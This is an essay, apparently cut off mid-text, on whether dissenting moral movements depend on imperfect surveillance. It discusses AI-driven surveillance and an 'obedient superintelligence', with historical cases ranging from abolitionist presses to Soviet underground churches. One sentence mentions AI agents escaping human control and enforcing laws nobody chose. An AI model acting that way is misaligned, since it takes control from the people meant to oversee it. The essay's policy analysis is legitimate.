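# Imperfect surveillance and the survival of dissenting moral movements

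## Why might new moral views need gaps in surveillance?

Many moral views that are now ordinary began among people whom the authorities treated as criminals. Americans who helped slaves escape before the Civil War broke federal law. Soviet citizens who retyped banned books risked prison, and men who had sex with men were committing a crime in every American state as late as 1960. Each of these groups was a dissenting moral movement, a group of people who hold, practise or spread a moral view that the authorities or the majority condemn.

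Dissenting moral movements may have survived because no state could watch everyone, or punish everyone it caught. If so, near-perfect monitoring would have ended many of them when they had only a few dozen members, and a future government that had it could end new ones. Privacy advocates have made this argument for more than a decade, and its latest versions concern artificial intelligence.

### Marlinspike's thought experiment

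Moxie Marlinspike, a developer of encrypted messaging software, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2013, just after the exposure of the American surveillance programme PRISM. *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (Marlinspike, 2013) responds to people who see no harm in surveillance because they have nothing to hide. Minnesota had just legalised same-sex marriage, and Colorado and Washington had just legalised marijuana. Yet Minnesota's sodomy law had stood until 2001, and marijuana users in the other two states had been offenders until the law changed. If the police in all three states had immediately caught and jailed every offender from the founding onward, Marlinspike asks, how could voters have decided that marijuana should be legal when nobody had ever used it, or approved same-sex marriage when nobody had ever seen or had a same-sex relationship?

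The argument so far is about missing information, which people might in principle get from a book. Marlinspike also argued that living inside a social order shapes what people want, and that talking about other orders cannot do the same, because the experiences that matter most are the ones that change what a person desires. On this view, a state that permitted every opinion but prevented every forbidden act could still halt moral change, since hardly anyone would come to want anything different. He added that people in power will therefore always encourage talk and never action, which is hard to reconcile with the Soviet Union's imprisonment of people for what they typed.

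The claim about desire is plausible for drugs and love, which people judge partly by trying them, though Marlinspike supports it with little more than an appeal to what any teenager knows. It is much weaker for slavery, because nobody had to break a law to find out what slavery did to the enslaved, and a free person could come to oppose it through scripture or a former slave's testimony. The argument that people must be able to do forbidden things, which descends from John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living", is also different from the argument that they must be able to talk and read about them, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

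### Schneier's sequence

Security technologist Bruce Schneier brought Marlinspike's thought experiment to a wider readership within weeks, in *The Value of Breaking the Law* (Schneier, 2013). *Surveillance Kills Freedom By Killing Experimentation* (Schneier, 2018) then described how moral views change in stages. Gay relationships went from immoral and illegal, to somewhat moral and tolerated, to moral and legal, and marijuana is partway through the same change. Schneier argues that privacy matters most at the start, when people experiment, find each other and begin to organise. He grants that publicity eventually defeated the prejudice against gay people, and that the marijuana story is more complicated than a few early smokers not getting caught.

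Secrecy often has little to do with the middle stage. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, gives the example of blasphemy. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s because police and prosecutors had other priorities, even though they could easily see the offence. Many of those countries have since repealed the laws.

In July 2026 Schneier and Jon Penney, who studies how surveillance makes people conform, applied the sequence to AI in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Penney and Schneier 2026). They expect systems that will, in real time, detect a jaywalker, add the offence to the person's official record, and notify both the person and the authorities. They worry less about the fines than about the chilling effect, in which people avoid even lawful or harmless acts because they fear being watched or punished. A counterculture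 has to experiment before it can show everyone else that morality can change. To the extent that AI surveillance chills these experiments, they write, "social progress becomes impossible".

In his 2018 essay, Schneier wavers between claiming that people could not shed inherited moral assumptions without privacy and claiming only that they would have "a much harder time" doing so. A single movement that grew under full observation would refute the first claim, but refuting the second would require showing that closely watched movements did about as well as hidden ones.

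### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A new moral view starts with a few holders.
2. Those holders need to practise the view, or at least to meet, write and read, before it can win over anyone else.
3. The authority would stop them if it knew who they were and what they were doing.
4. The authority does not know, or it knows and cannot act.

Conclusion: take away the gap in step 4 and the view dies with its first holders.

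Step 1 is almost a truism. Step 2 fails wherever people can reach a view and pass it on by lawful means or by watching another country. A commenter called Woo made this objection on Schneier's 2013 post, suggesting that people could try the banned practice somewhere else. Minnesotans, for example, could look at Massachusetts, where same-sex couples had been marrying since 2004. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, replied that people must be able to leave and find somewhere that will let them in. Examples from elsewhere also help only as long as some places stay lax.

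Step 3 fails if the authority knows about the dissenters and leaves them alone, as with blasphemy, or if punishment does not work. A third reader pointed out that the Jim Crow segregation laws were very well enforced until the civil rights movement began to break them openly and in large numbers. Those protesters wanted the police and the cameras to see them. Mill thought that persecution generally succeeds unless the heretics are too numerous to persecute effectively, which would explain why open defiance came late. Step 4 fails if the archives show that the police had the names, the addresses and enough officers, and the movement survived anyway.

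An older argument points the opposite way. In his inaugural address of March 1869, Ulysses Grant said he knew no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution" (quoted in *The best way to get a bad law repealed is to enforce it*, a page on the history of the saying). Drivers, for example, put up with absurdly low speed limits because the police rarely enforce them. A ticket for every offence would soon produce a campaign for higher limits.

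The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Schneier thinks that modern surveillance would have closed the speakeasies, stopped recipes for home-made spirits from spreading and reduced talk of repeal, so the law might still be in force. Grant's rule predicts that a nation of drinkers, all facing certain punishment, would have repealed it sooner. We can't test which is right, but Grant's mechanism requires that the law affect a large number of people who can vote. That is true of laws against drinking or driving offences, but not of laws against a small, widely condemned minority. Strict enforcement against gay men in the 1950s, for example, would have inconvenienced few other voters. The objection, though strong for popular vices, is therefore weak for most of the movements discussed here.

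The sociologist Heinrich Popitz raised a different difficulty in 1968. As Rauhut (2013) summarises it in *Beliefs about lying and spreading of dishonesty*, if every violation came to light, people would learn how common violations are, more would join in, and the norm would collapse. This holds only where people underestimate how often others break the rule. Even then, Maes and Opp found in *When is ignorance bliss?* that disclosing the true rate can either set off a cascade of violation or strengthen the norm, using a model in which each person's behaviour depends on how many others break it. Both effects depend on the rate being made public. A government that keeps its files closed can learn the true rate while its citizens go on underestimating it.

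### Four things that "surveillance" runs together

The police Marlinspike imagines see every offence, identify every offender and jail them all. Real authorities have always had these abilities to different degrees, and it helps to distinguish four: observing, which is recording that something happened; identifying, which is tying it to a particular person; understanding, which is working out what it meant; and punishing, which is imposing a penalty for it.

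Penney and Schneier describe Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities had blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, a camera at a major intersection recorded his face, software matched the face to his name, and a large electronic billboard displayed both, along with his citizen number and a message that he was untrustworthy. The system could observe, identify and punish him without analysing anything he had said or thought.

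Dissent is harder to police than debt because so much of it consists of what people say. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes two reports a private detective might write. A surveillance report covers where the target went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while a spying report covers what was said in the conversations. Governments have long been able to collect the information in a surveillance report on a mass scale. Spying used to require a person to listen to every conversation, and Schneier expects AI to remove that limit.

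Any of the four can be missing while the others work. Police can read and understand an anonymous pamphlet but have nobody to arrest. They can know who sent a coded letter without being able to understand it. Custers reports that police often switch off number-plate readers, which observe and identify very well, because they produce more alerts than officers can follow up.

Coverage here means the share of what people say and do that the authority observes, and enforcement means what it does in response, from a warning to prison or death. Marlinspike's thought experiment sets both to their maximum, so it cannot show which of them would do the damage. A state with high coverage and mild enforcement might stop far less than one with patchy coverage and terrible punishments.

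Technology can also enforce a rule by making it impossible to break. Custers mentions software that prevents drones from flying near airports. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes the possibility of disobedience as an accidental virtue of ordinary law, because people can always break a law, whatever the consequences, and can do so together in public to demand change. Preventive enforcement removes that option, and may do so without anyone noticing.

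A moral movement depends on both formation, in which a person comes to hold a new moral view, and spread, in which the view passes to others. Marlinspike's questions about marijuana and marriage are mostly about formation, and Schneier's remarks on community building are mostly about spread. A government might fail completely to prevent formation, since people go on falling in love and reading old books, and still prevent spread. Many people would then privately hold the same forbidden view, each believing that they were nearly alone. If the monitoring ever lapsed, such a view could revive quickly because people would already hold it, unlike a view that had never formed.

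### Obedient superintelligence and its commanders

Every authority in history has worked through people, who get tired, take bribes, sympathise with suspects and sometimes refuse orders. An obedient superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than people, carries out its commanders' orders and does not refuse on moral grounds. Its commanders might be a cabinet, a dictator or the heads of a company.

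The computer scientist Boaz Barak describes something close to this in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (Windows on Theory, 2025). The AI's only goal would be to obey the intent as well as the wording of its instructions, and it would report faithfully on its reasoning and actions. It would not have to love humanity or be incapable of carrying out harmful orders. Barak treats obedience and intelligence as independent, so an AI could have any amount of each. He believes such systems are achievable, though the essay does not argue for this. *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment* contrasts obedience with another possible aim for AI developers, an AI that has its own ethical values and principles. Such an AI might decline to draw up a list of heretics.

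Barak is optimistic about AI but counts too much obedience among its dangers. He recalls Edward Snowden, who exposed American mass surveillance, and Mark Felt, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, and doubts that any government would willingly deploy an AI that behaved as they did. Junior officials also leave gaps in surveillance, as when a postal clerk does not open a parcel or a policeman warns a bar before a raid. A state that replaced them with obedient machines would close those gaps.

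*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) connects gaps in enforcement to legal reform. Enforcement today is partial because officials have limited attention and agencies have limited staff. AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could detect and penalise even trivial offences, and people who wanted to challenge a law might face sanctions before they could bring their case to court. The paper also considers AI agents that escape human control and enforce the law in ways nobody chose. An obedient superintelligence would not do this, but its use would be constrained only by the limits its commanders accept.

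### Why the argument needs a historical test

A thought experiment in which the police catch everyone assumes its conclusion. It can't show whether actual movements depended on gaps in surveillance, or which of the four abilities the authorities lacked. Penney and Schneier say that AI surveillance has no real historical precursors, and that even the FBI's wiretaps and index cards, or East Germany's networks of human informers, look archaic beside it. If they are right, no past case can show what near-total coverage would do, but past cases can still test steps 2 to 4. Abolitionist presses, underground churches, the Soviet bloc's samizdat (uncensored texts that readers copied and passed on) and the early gay-rights networks all faced authorities who wanted to stop them, and surviving records often show how much those authorities knew. These cases are a biased sample because all four movements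 survived. If a well-informed police force destroyed other movements at the start, there may be little record of them outside police files.

"Moral progress" here means only changes that most readers now endorse, such as the end of slavery, freedom of worship and the legal equality of gay people. The argument does not depend on whether societies discover moral truths or invent them, because in either case we can ask whether these changes would have happened under closer surveillance.

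Gaps in surveillance also protect bad causes. One of Schneier's readers asked whether the Nazis had also needed to break the law to gain power. Custers, who compares lawbreaking to genetic mutation, concedes that most departures from the rules are no improvement, but sees them as valuable because they give legislators and courts a choice. Some freedoms are also worth losing, and the University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* gives the examples of keeping slaves and putting children to work in factories. Abolition had to be enforced against people who would have kept owning slaves if nobody had been watching.

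## How did abolitionist presses survive?

American abolitionists wanted slavery to end immediately, and in the 1830s they spread that view mainly through print. Most worked openly, and their editors published under their own names from offices that any hostile mayor or mob could find. The slaveholding states had harsh laws against antislavery writing and usually knew who had written it. The case is therefore a good test of step 4 of the argument, the claim that the authority either does not know about a condemned movement or cannot act against it.

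### Walker's *Appeal*

The clearest example of concealment is also an early one, David Walker's *Appeal*. Walker, a free-born Black man from Wilmington, North Carolina, sold used clothing in Boston. In September 1829 he published the 76-page pamphlet, in which he argued that slavery defied God and that enslaved people should fight to free themselves. An introduction to Walker's *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the United States* describes how Black sailors smuggled copies south, some of them sewn into the lining of the sailors' clothes.

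The first known delivery, sixty copies of the book shipped to Savannah in December 1829, failed when the Black preacher who received them handed them to the police. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Spooked the South* lists later deliveries of twenty copies to Georgia's capital, thirty to Virginia, others to New Orleans and Charleston, and more than 200 to the Carolinas before the end of 1830. The police sent undercover agents into Black communities but still missed most of the copies, some of which seem to have passed through networks of runaways.

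Southern legislators could not read everything that came through a port, so they targeted the people who might carry or read the pamphlet. Within weeks of the Savannah seizure, Georgia banned Black sailors from its ports and made circulating such literature punishable by death. North Carolina's legislature met in secret session in November 1830. According to NCpedia, it set harsh penalties for teaching slaves to read or write, ordered the confinement of any Black person who arrived by ship, and forbade Black residents to have contact with incoming vessels. These laws needed very little surveillance, because a harbour official who could detain every Black sailor did not have to find a pamphlet on any of them, but they also affected a great many people who had never heard of Walker.

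The day after the Savannah seizure, the city's mayor wrote to Harrison Gray Otis, the mayor of Boston, asking him to punish Walker. Otis thought the pamphlet "extremely bad" but could find no Massachusetts law against it. He sent men to question Walker, who readily admitted writing it and said he meant to send out more copies at his own expense. Otis could only warn ship captains. Walker died in 1830, probably of tuberculosis, though many people believed slaveholders had him poisoned.

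Within days, Georgia's officials knew Walker's name and city. They were about to make circulating his work a capital crime, but they had no power over him. Better surveillance in Savannah might have caught more pamphlets, but it would not have stopped Walker from printing them.

### *The Liberator* and its angry readers

William Lloyd Garrison, a white abolitionist, began publishing his weekly paper *The Liberator* in Boston in January 1831. That August in Virginia, Nat Turner led the deadliest slave rebellion in American history, and many slaveholders blamed Garrison. Several of them wrote to Boston's mayor, Harrison Gray Otis, in October. Mrs. Lawrence Lewis, a granddaughter of Martha Washington, complained that Garrison was "protected by your Laws". Benjamin Faneuil Hunt wrote from Charleston to ask how Bostonians regarded Garrison's conduct.

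Robert Hayne, a senator from South Carolina, asked Otis only to find out who had mailed him a copy of *The Liberator* from Boston, using the handwriting on the address. A modern postal service could trace a sender far better, but everyone already knew that Garrison edited the paper. He went on publishing it until 1865.

### The mail campaign of 1835

In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society, founded in Philadelphia two years earlier, tried to reach the South openly and on a far larger scale by mailing unsolicited newspapers and tracts to southern ministers, editors and other prominent white people. *The Law and Mob Law in Attacks on Antislavery Newspapers* (Kielbowicz, 2006) puts the total at more than a million pamphlets over two years. For comparison, all the daily newspapers in the United States had a combined circulation of about 78,000 in 1830.

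The historian Richard John describes the destruction of abolitionist tracts at Charleston in his book *Spreading the News*, part of which he read aloud on BackStory's *How Much Is Too Much?*. Alfred Huger, the city's postmaster, feared that a mob would attack the mail if he delivered the tracts, so he put them aside in sacks marked "suspicious". On the night of 29 July, a group called the Lynch Men forced a window of the post office with a crowbar and took the sacks. The next night they burned the tracts, along with effigies of three leading abolitionists, in front of a crowd of 2,000, about a seventh of the city's white population.

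Huger then asked the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, what to do. Kendall admitted that he had no legal authority to exclude the tracts, but told Huger that postal officers owed a higher obligation to their communities than to the laws, and that if people perverted the laws to destroy the community, "it is patriotism to disregard them". Most southern postmasters took this as permission to stop delivering the tracts. Samuel Gouverneur, the postmaster of New York, refused to send them south. BuzzFeed News' *The Post Office Has Always Been Political* reports that he claimed, on weak legal grounds, to be bound by South Carolina's laws, and later felt vindicated because no abolitionist had sued him.

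Junior postal officials stopped abolitionist mailings that federal law had not banned. They didn't need to spy on anyone, because postmasters could easily tell bundles of newspapers from a known society apart from private letters.

President Andrew Jackson wanted a firmer basis for this, and in his annual message that December he asked Congress to prohibit, "under severe penalties", the mailing to the South of publications meant to incite slaves to revolt. The debate that followed was partly about who should control censorship. Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint the main documents in *The Post-Office Controversy*. Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, a leading defender of slavery, opposed Jackson's plan because he saw that his enemies might one day control a central censor. He argued that if Congress could decide which papers were incendiary, it could also decide which were not,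 and force the southern states to let them in. He proposed instead that postmasters should refuse any item whose circulation the receiving state had banned.

Representative Hiland Hall of Vermont objected to any censorship of the mails, partly on practical grounds. He argued that enforcing Jackson's law would require a censor near every printing press to examine every issue of every periodical. If the government relied on postmasters instead, thousands of them would be judging publications in secret, after an "inquisitorial scrutiny" of the mail. Hall thought no free people would tolerate this for long. He was right that examining every publication would have taken an enormous staff, but the southern states had already stopped most of the tracts without one.

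Neither Jackson's proposal nor Calhoun's became law. The Post Office Act of 1836 mainly reformed finances and contracts, but one section made it a crime for a postmaster to "unlawfully detain" a letter, pamphlet or newspaper to prevent its delivery. The penalty was a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison and a permanent ban from the office. The legal historian William Wiecek, in *Civil Liberties and the Antislavery Controversy*, thinks that Congress did this inadvertently. The section formally protected abolitionist mail, but the Act did not define an unlawful detention. As Gillman and colleagues explain, many later postmasters general held that state bans made it illegal to deliver antislavery literature in those states.

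The society had given up the campaign by 1837. Individuals kept mailing antislavery publications to strangers for decades, as *Sharing Frederick Douglass in Antebellum America* documents, though on a much smaller scale. Southern post offices were still holding back some northern newspapers and books on the eve of the Civil War.

### Mobs in the free states

Several northern legislatures considered restricting talk of slavery, but none did, so people who wanted to silence an abolitionist paper had to do it themselves. Kielbowicz counts about twenty incidents in northern and border states between 1833 and 1860 in which a large part of a community asserted a legal right to suppress a paper. Most of these attacks silenced the paper at least for a time. In October 1835 a Boston crowd of about 5,000 ransacked the offices of *The Liberator* and assaulted Garrison, whom the authorities then accused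 of inciting the riot.

The local elite often led these mobs. Leonard Richards took the title of his 1970 history of them, "Gentlemen of Property and Standing", from a phrase of the period. According to a summary of the research by History News Network, such men were more likely than others to organise the mobs and were also the largest occupational group in them. Because the mob and the authorities overlapped in many towns, police inaction was rarely due to a failure of surveillance.

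James Birney's experience in Cincinnati shows how public the process could be. Birney, a former Kentucky slaveholder, had freed his slaves and become an abolitionist. After threats of violence made him give up on publishing in Kentucky, he moved across the Ohio River and started a weekly, the *Philanthropist*, in January 1836. Cincinnati depended partly on trade with the South, and his opponents feared for their business.

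Birney's *Proceedings Against the Liberty of the Press* (1836) describes a meeting, with the mayor presiding and the city's postmaster as a vice president, that resolved to suppress any paper set up to discuss slavery. At midnight on 12 July, thirty or forty men posted sentries along the street, broke into the premises of Birney's printer and dismantled the press. The noise was loud enough to wake the neighbours, but the night watch did not interfere. A placard then warned that the citizens would treat any new press as an act of defiance. On 23 July another large meeting resolved that only closing the paper could prevent violence, and a committee of prominent men, including seven leading lawyers, demanded that the Ohio Anti-Slavery Society close it. The society refused in writing. On 30 July a mob wrecked the office again and threw the press into the river.

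Even so, the *Philanthropist* continued. According to BlackPast's *Cincinnati Race Riots*, the society had put up a $2,000 guarantee and claimed that the paper represented some twelve thousand people in Ohio. A court later awarded damages for the lost property. Another mob destroyed the print shop in 1841, and the paper again resumed publication.

Elijah Lovejoy had similar enemies and less protection. He edited the *Observer* in St. Louis, in the slave state of Missouri, until repeated raids drove him across the Mississippi to Alton, Illinois, in July 1836. Raiders pushed his first Alton press into the river almost as soon as it arrived. Other mobs destroyed two more in August and September 1837. When a fourth was on its way, Lovejoy and his friends formed an armed company to guard it and asked the mayor to lead them. The mayor declined, and the city council refused his request for special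 constables. On the night of 7 November a mob set fire to the roof of the warehouse where the press was stored, shot Lovejoy dead and smashed the press.

Moving to Illinois, a free state, did not save Lovejoy. He had estimated that four-fifths of Alton approved of an earlier attack. In January 1838 a jury acquitted the men accused of the attack that killed him. The jury's foreman had led public meetings against Lovejoy, and the attorney general of Illinois, who had argued for suppressing the paper before the attack, helped defend the accused.

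Yet mobs were less effective than a law against abolitionist presses would have been. A mob could wreck a press in Alton or Cincinnati, but it had no power over a printer in the next town, and each attack had to be organised afresh. Attacks also drew attention. Before launching his paper, Birney predicted that a mob would create five abolitionists in Ohio for every one already there, and after Lovejoy's death many editors and ministers defended press freedom. Historians disagree about how far this helped. Michael Kent Curtis emphasises the support that the killing brought to the movement, while Jeff Rutenbeck finds that newspapers were more divided. In any case, the movement did not shrink, and by 1838 the American Anti-Slavery Society had 1,346 local chapters.

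### What happened in the South

In the slave states, open abolitionism almost disappeared. Mobs attacked fewer antislavery papers there than in the North, mostly because state bans had left few to attack. The authorities had only nineteenth-century police forces and patchy coverage, but severe penalties, control of ports and post offices, and white residents willing to inform and intimidate were enough to suppress open abolitionism.

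A later case suggests that suppression mattered, because abolitionists had a wider potential audience among white southerners than the society's mailings reached. Those mailings went largely to people with a stake in slavery, who were unlikely converts. In June 1845 Cassius Clay, a Kentuckian, launched the *True American* in Lexington and aimed it at white workers who owned no slaves. Within two months, by his own count, it had 700 subscribers in Kentucky and 2,700 elsewhere. That August a public meeting appointed a committee of sixty, which dismantled the press and shipped it to Cincinnati.

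Kentucky was a border state that had not banned discussion of abolition, so this is weaker evidence about Georgia or South Carolina. William Bailey even kept an antislavery paper going in Newport for nearly ten years, despite arson and beatings. Still, if a Kentucky paper could find hundreds of local readers that quickly, lack of interest alone probably doesn't explain the silence further south.

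Suppression in the southern states mostly limited the spread of antislavery views among white people who could vote. Enslaved people knew that slavery was wrong without reading pamphlets, and no law could prevent them from thinking so.

### What was left for concealment to explain?

Abolitionist presses survived more because they were outside the reach of southern law than because southern surveillance was imperfect. If the southern police of 1830 had been able to find every forbidden pamphlet and every runaway, but had gained no authority outside the South, Walker's *Appeal* would have reached far fewer southern readers. Walker could still have printed it in Boston, and Henry Highland Garnet, a Black minister and editor, could still have reprinted it in New York in 1848, when it found a new and wider audience. *The Liberator* and the *Philanthropist* would also have come out as before. But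 if Georgia's laws had applied in Massachusetts, officers could easily have arrested Walker and Garrison without any better surveillance.

The second change would have done more damage to the presses than the first. The presses survived because hostile states lacked jurisdiction over them and northern legislatures would not pass the laws southerners wanted. Money and local supporters kept some of them running despite mob attacks.

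Concealment mattered much more for helping people escape than for publishing. State borders no longer offered the same protection, because federal law required the return of fugitives even from free states. William Still was a clerk at the Pennsylvania Anti-Slavery Society, which had a public office in Philadelphia and was open about its opinions but secretive about the fugitives it helped. He helped fugitives there in the 1850s and kept records of their stories, which he published only in 1872, after slavery had ended.

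Escapes also supplied the public movement with witnesses. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland in 1838, became one of the best-known speakers at the American Anti-Slavery Society's meetings. If the South had caught every runaway, he and many others could not have told northern audiences what slavery was like. This is probably the strongest point for the surveillance argument in the American case. Without these speakers, northerners would have had fewer and weaker witnesses, but still some. Walker was born free and wrote about what he had seen on his travels, and Birney had owned slaves himself.

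## How did underground churches survive?

Garrison could print in Boston because Georgia's laws did not apply there. Most underground churches had no such refuge, since their members lived under the government that had banned them. This was true of Christians in the Roman Empire, the Soviet Union and China, but different gaps in enforcement helped them in each place. Roman officials mostly did not look for Christians. The Soviet police knew many believers by name but had trouble finding their printing presses. The Chinese police often know both the people and the places, and choose which congregations to break up.

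### Rome's refusal to search

In about 112 Pliny the Younger, who governed Bithynia and Pontus in what is now northern Turkey, asked the emperor Trajan how to deal with Christians. Local people had denounced some to him, and an anonymous pamphlet named many more. Pliny asked each suspect three times whether they were Christian. He executed those who kept saying yes, except Roman citizens, whom he sent to Rome. He released people who denied it, prayed to the Roman gods, offered incense and wine to the emperor's statue and cursed Christ.

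Trajan approved of Pliny's approach and replied that "Christians are not to be sought out" (translation reproduced in Nemo's Library's *Letters of Pliny the Younger*, 2021). If an accuser proved the charge in court, the governor should punish the Christian, but he should pardon anyone who would worship the gods, whatever that person had done before. He should ignore anonymous accusations.

Being a Christian could therefore carry the death penalty, but the state would not investigate it, so Christians were in danger mainly when somebody was willing to accuse them openly. The church historian Eusebius, in an account available in English on SermonIndex, thought the ruling had checked the persecution to some degree, although hostile crowds and local rulers still found pretexts for attacks. The Christian writer Tertullian mocked the ruling for punishing Christians as if they were guilty while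 declining to look for them as if they were innocent.

Pliny expected the offer of pardon to win most Christians back. He told Trajan, in the version published by Fordham University, that the almost deserted temples were filling again and people were once more buying animals for sacrifice. He may have been right about his own province that year, but Christianity kept spreading for more than a century under roughly this policy.

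The emperor Decius took a different approach in 249, when he ordered all the empire's inhabitants to sacrifice to the Roman gods. The text of his edict does not survive, as *Cyprian, On the Lapsed XXVII* explains, so historians reconstruct it from people's reactions and from the certificates it produced. Towns and villages set up commissions to supervise the sacrifices. Each person poured a libation, burned incense or tasted the sacrificial meat in front of the commissioners, then gave them a written declaration of loyalty to the gods, which the commissioners signed as witnesses. More than forty of these certificates survive, mostly from Egypt. One, which Papyrus Stories' *Imperial Decrees, Animal Sacrifices, and Christian Persecution* (2019) reproduces, ends with two men, Aurelius Serenus and Aurelius Hermas, confirming that they saw the holder sacrifice.

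Under Trajan an accuser had to identify a Christian, but Decius required everyone to prove that they were willing to honour the gods, an early attempt at a universal check. It partly worked, since large numbers of Christians sacrificed. Others refused and died, fled, or went into hiding. Some, according to EBSCO, got their certificates through bribery or subterfuge, and in 251 Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, rebuked Christians who had bought certificates without sacrificing.

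Honest commissioners and better records would have caught the people who paid bribes, but they would not have stopped those who sacrificed once and then went back to church. The certificate recorded one sacrifice on one day, and the church, after a bitter argument, decided that most of the lapsed could return after penance. Decius would have needed to keep checking to stop them, and he died in battle in 251.

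Diocletian's persecution, which began in 303, targeted what the church needed to function. He ordered officials to demolish church buildings, burn the scriptures and later imprison the clergy, and a general order to sacrifice followed in 304. Official minutes from Cirta, in North Africa, record the bishop telling officials that his readers had the scriptures at home and that two municipal clerks knew who the readers were. The officials then went from house to house collecting the volumes. Enforcement was much weaker in Gaul and Britain, where Constantius pulled down churches but seems to have done little more. In 311 Galerius, who had been one of the chief persecutors, gave up and legalised Christian worship, admitting that many Christians had held firm.

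By the time Rome first tried to check everyone, under Decius, there were probably millions of Christians. It had largely left them alone while they were few. This fits Mill's view that persecution succeeds unless the heretics have become too numerous, and is good evidence for the surveillance argument. If Rome had run a check like Decius's in 112 and repeated it every year, it would have faced a much smaller church.

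### The secret Baptist presses

Soviet law permitted worship only inside registered prayer houses and banned Sunday schools and church charity. In 1961 a group of Baptists led by Gennady Kryuchkov broke with their official leadership because they thought it had given in to state interference. They formed their own Council of Churches and deliberately ignored the state's restrictions. Time magazine estimated their following at 100,000 or more in the mid-1970s, though nobody could count unregistered congregations accurately.

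The state allowed far fewer Bibles than believers needed, so the group made its own, at first with typewriters, photography and simple duplicators. After several years of work it built an offset press, and in 1971 it founded an illegal publishing house called Khristianin ("The Christian"). Time's *Religion* pages reported that the press produced 40,000 Bibles, hymnals and other works in about 18 months.

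*Nonconformist Religiosity in the Soviet Union* (Kurilov and Nikolskaya, 2023) describes how the underground press Khristianin avoided the KGB, the Soviet security police. Khristianin had several printing sites, usually in hidden rooms in private houses. The printers, most of them young women, left their jobs and families without saying goodbye and worked far from home, where nobody knew them. The families who hid them stayed away from religious activity and taught their children to say nothing. If anyone suspected the police were watching the house, the printers stopped work and left. A much larger group of helpers collected money, bought supplies and delivered the finished books.

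One of these sites was the attic of David Koop, a driver with five children who lived in Ivangorod, on the border with Estonia. Three printers lived in the attic with their beds, food and equipment, and went outside only at night. They ran the power cable along a heating pipe to hide how much electricity they used. Buying enough paper was harder, because shops in Leningrad limited each customer to two packs. A church member in the city went shopping with his sister and his 12-year-old son, and other believers stored the paper in a village shed until they had enough for a lorry.

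The KGB knew that a press was operating somewhere in the west of the Leningrad region, but it needed an informer to learn the address. On 21 March 1977 officers searched the house for hours and found the press and three tonnes of paper. A court sentenced Koop and the printers to between three and a half and five years. One of the printers, Larisa Zaitseva, received three and a half years for three or four months' work. Another woman who had printed there escaped arrest because she had recently moved to a different site.

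The KGB found its first Khristianin printing site in October 1974, on a Latvian farm. According to the Chronicle of Current Events' *Persecution of Religious Believers, 1974 (34.12)* (1974), an underground human rights bulletin, authorities watched the farm from helicopters for several days before 180 to 200 KGB officers and police surrounded it. They arrested seven printers and took nine tons of paper and 15,000 printed Gospels. In all, courts convicted 27 people of working for Khristianin, 19 of them women.

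The Baptists' secret presses depended more on not being found than any abolitionist paper did. No border kept the KGB out, and it did not hesitate to arrest printers once it found them. The Baptists took care to hide their electricity use and to buy paper in small amounts from many shops. If the KGB had been able to connect those purchases, or notice a house that used too much electricity, it would probably have closed the sites much sooner.

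Their congregations were far less secret. By late 1974 the Council of Churches said that courts had sentenced more than a thousand Baptists to long prison terms, and that the number was still growing. In Rostov in 1978, police waited outside meetings and pushed worshippers into buses. That March they jailed more than seventy members for 10 to 15 days. In May the congregation still told the city authorities in advance about an important prayer meeting, according to the Chronicle of Current Events' *Persecution of Believers, 1978 (49.14-2)* (2021). Police began mass arrests two days before the meeting.

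The Baptists themselves had given the authorities all the information they could want about this meeting. But the authorities had no punishment that would make people stop. Short jail terms didn't work, and long terms for every member would have meant imprisoning tens of thousands of people. Stalin might have done that, but his successors did not. Kurilov and Nikolskaya argue that the Baptists' willingness to go to prison slowly pushed the state towards a softer policy.

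### The Greek Catholics whom the police knew

The Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church (UGCC), which uses Eastern rites but accepts the pope's authority, was a much larger organisation. Bociurkiw's *The Catacomb Church* gives it more than four million members and nearly 2,700 priests at the time of the Second World War. After Soviet forces retook western Ukraine, the secret police arrested all its bishops there. In March 1946 a state-backed gathering of 214 priests and 19 laymen voted to merge the church into the Russian Orthodox Church, and the government treated it as dissolved. The UGCC's own history, *The Church in the underground 1946–1989*, says that the police arrested and convicted more than 800 priests in 1945 and 1946 alone, with sentences of 10 to 25 years.

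Many priests who survived the camps came back in the 1950s and resumed their ministry in secret. By the mid-1970s, according to Bociurkiw, the underground had at least 300 to 350 priests. Most priests of working age held ordinary jobs, partly because Soviet law punished the unemployed as "parasites". Volodymyr Sterniuk, who later headed the underground church, worked on an ambulance. Pavlo Vasylyk, another secret bishop, collected medicinal herbs for 23 years, which gave him an excuse to travel between congregations.

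Such jobs rarely fooled the authorities. Bociurkiw writes that in most cases the police seemed to know who the priests were. They often searched, questioned and fined them, but didn't arrest a priest unless he worked beyond a narrow circle of friends in private homes. Priests could survive on those terms without evading surveillance, and the police would have learned little new from better surveillance. But it would have made the limit easier to enforce, because a priest who quietly served thirty families rather than three was relying on the police not to notice.

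Prison could also make a priest more influential. Villagers often preferred priests who had returned from the camps over those who had joined the Orthodox Church in 1946, and some Orthodox clergy lost parishioners to the returned priests.

Many other Greek Catholics hid inside the Orthodox Church. Most of the priests who had formally converted remained Catholics at heart and kept up the old practices as far as they could. In 1973 a court tried three of these priests and three laymen for secretly producing more than 2,000 prayer books on state printing equipment in Lviv. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not hold because of social or political pressure. Such concealment kept churches open, but it became less effective with time. As the converted priests died, graduates of Orthodox seminaries replaced some of them, and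 they did not necessarily share the old loyalties.

The church began to come into the open in October 1987, when two bishops and several priests announced themselves publicly, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine. It became legal on 1 December 1989, when the Soviet Union was already liberalising. The church had never defeated the police, but it had survived until the policy against it ended.

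### Small groups, new leaders and family teaching

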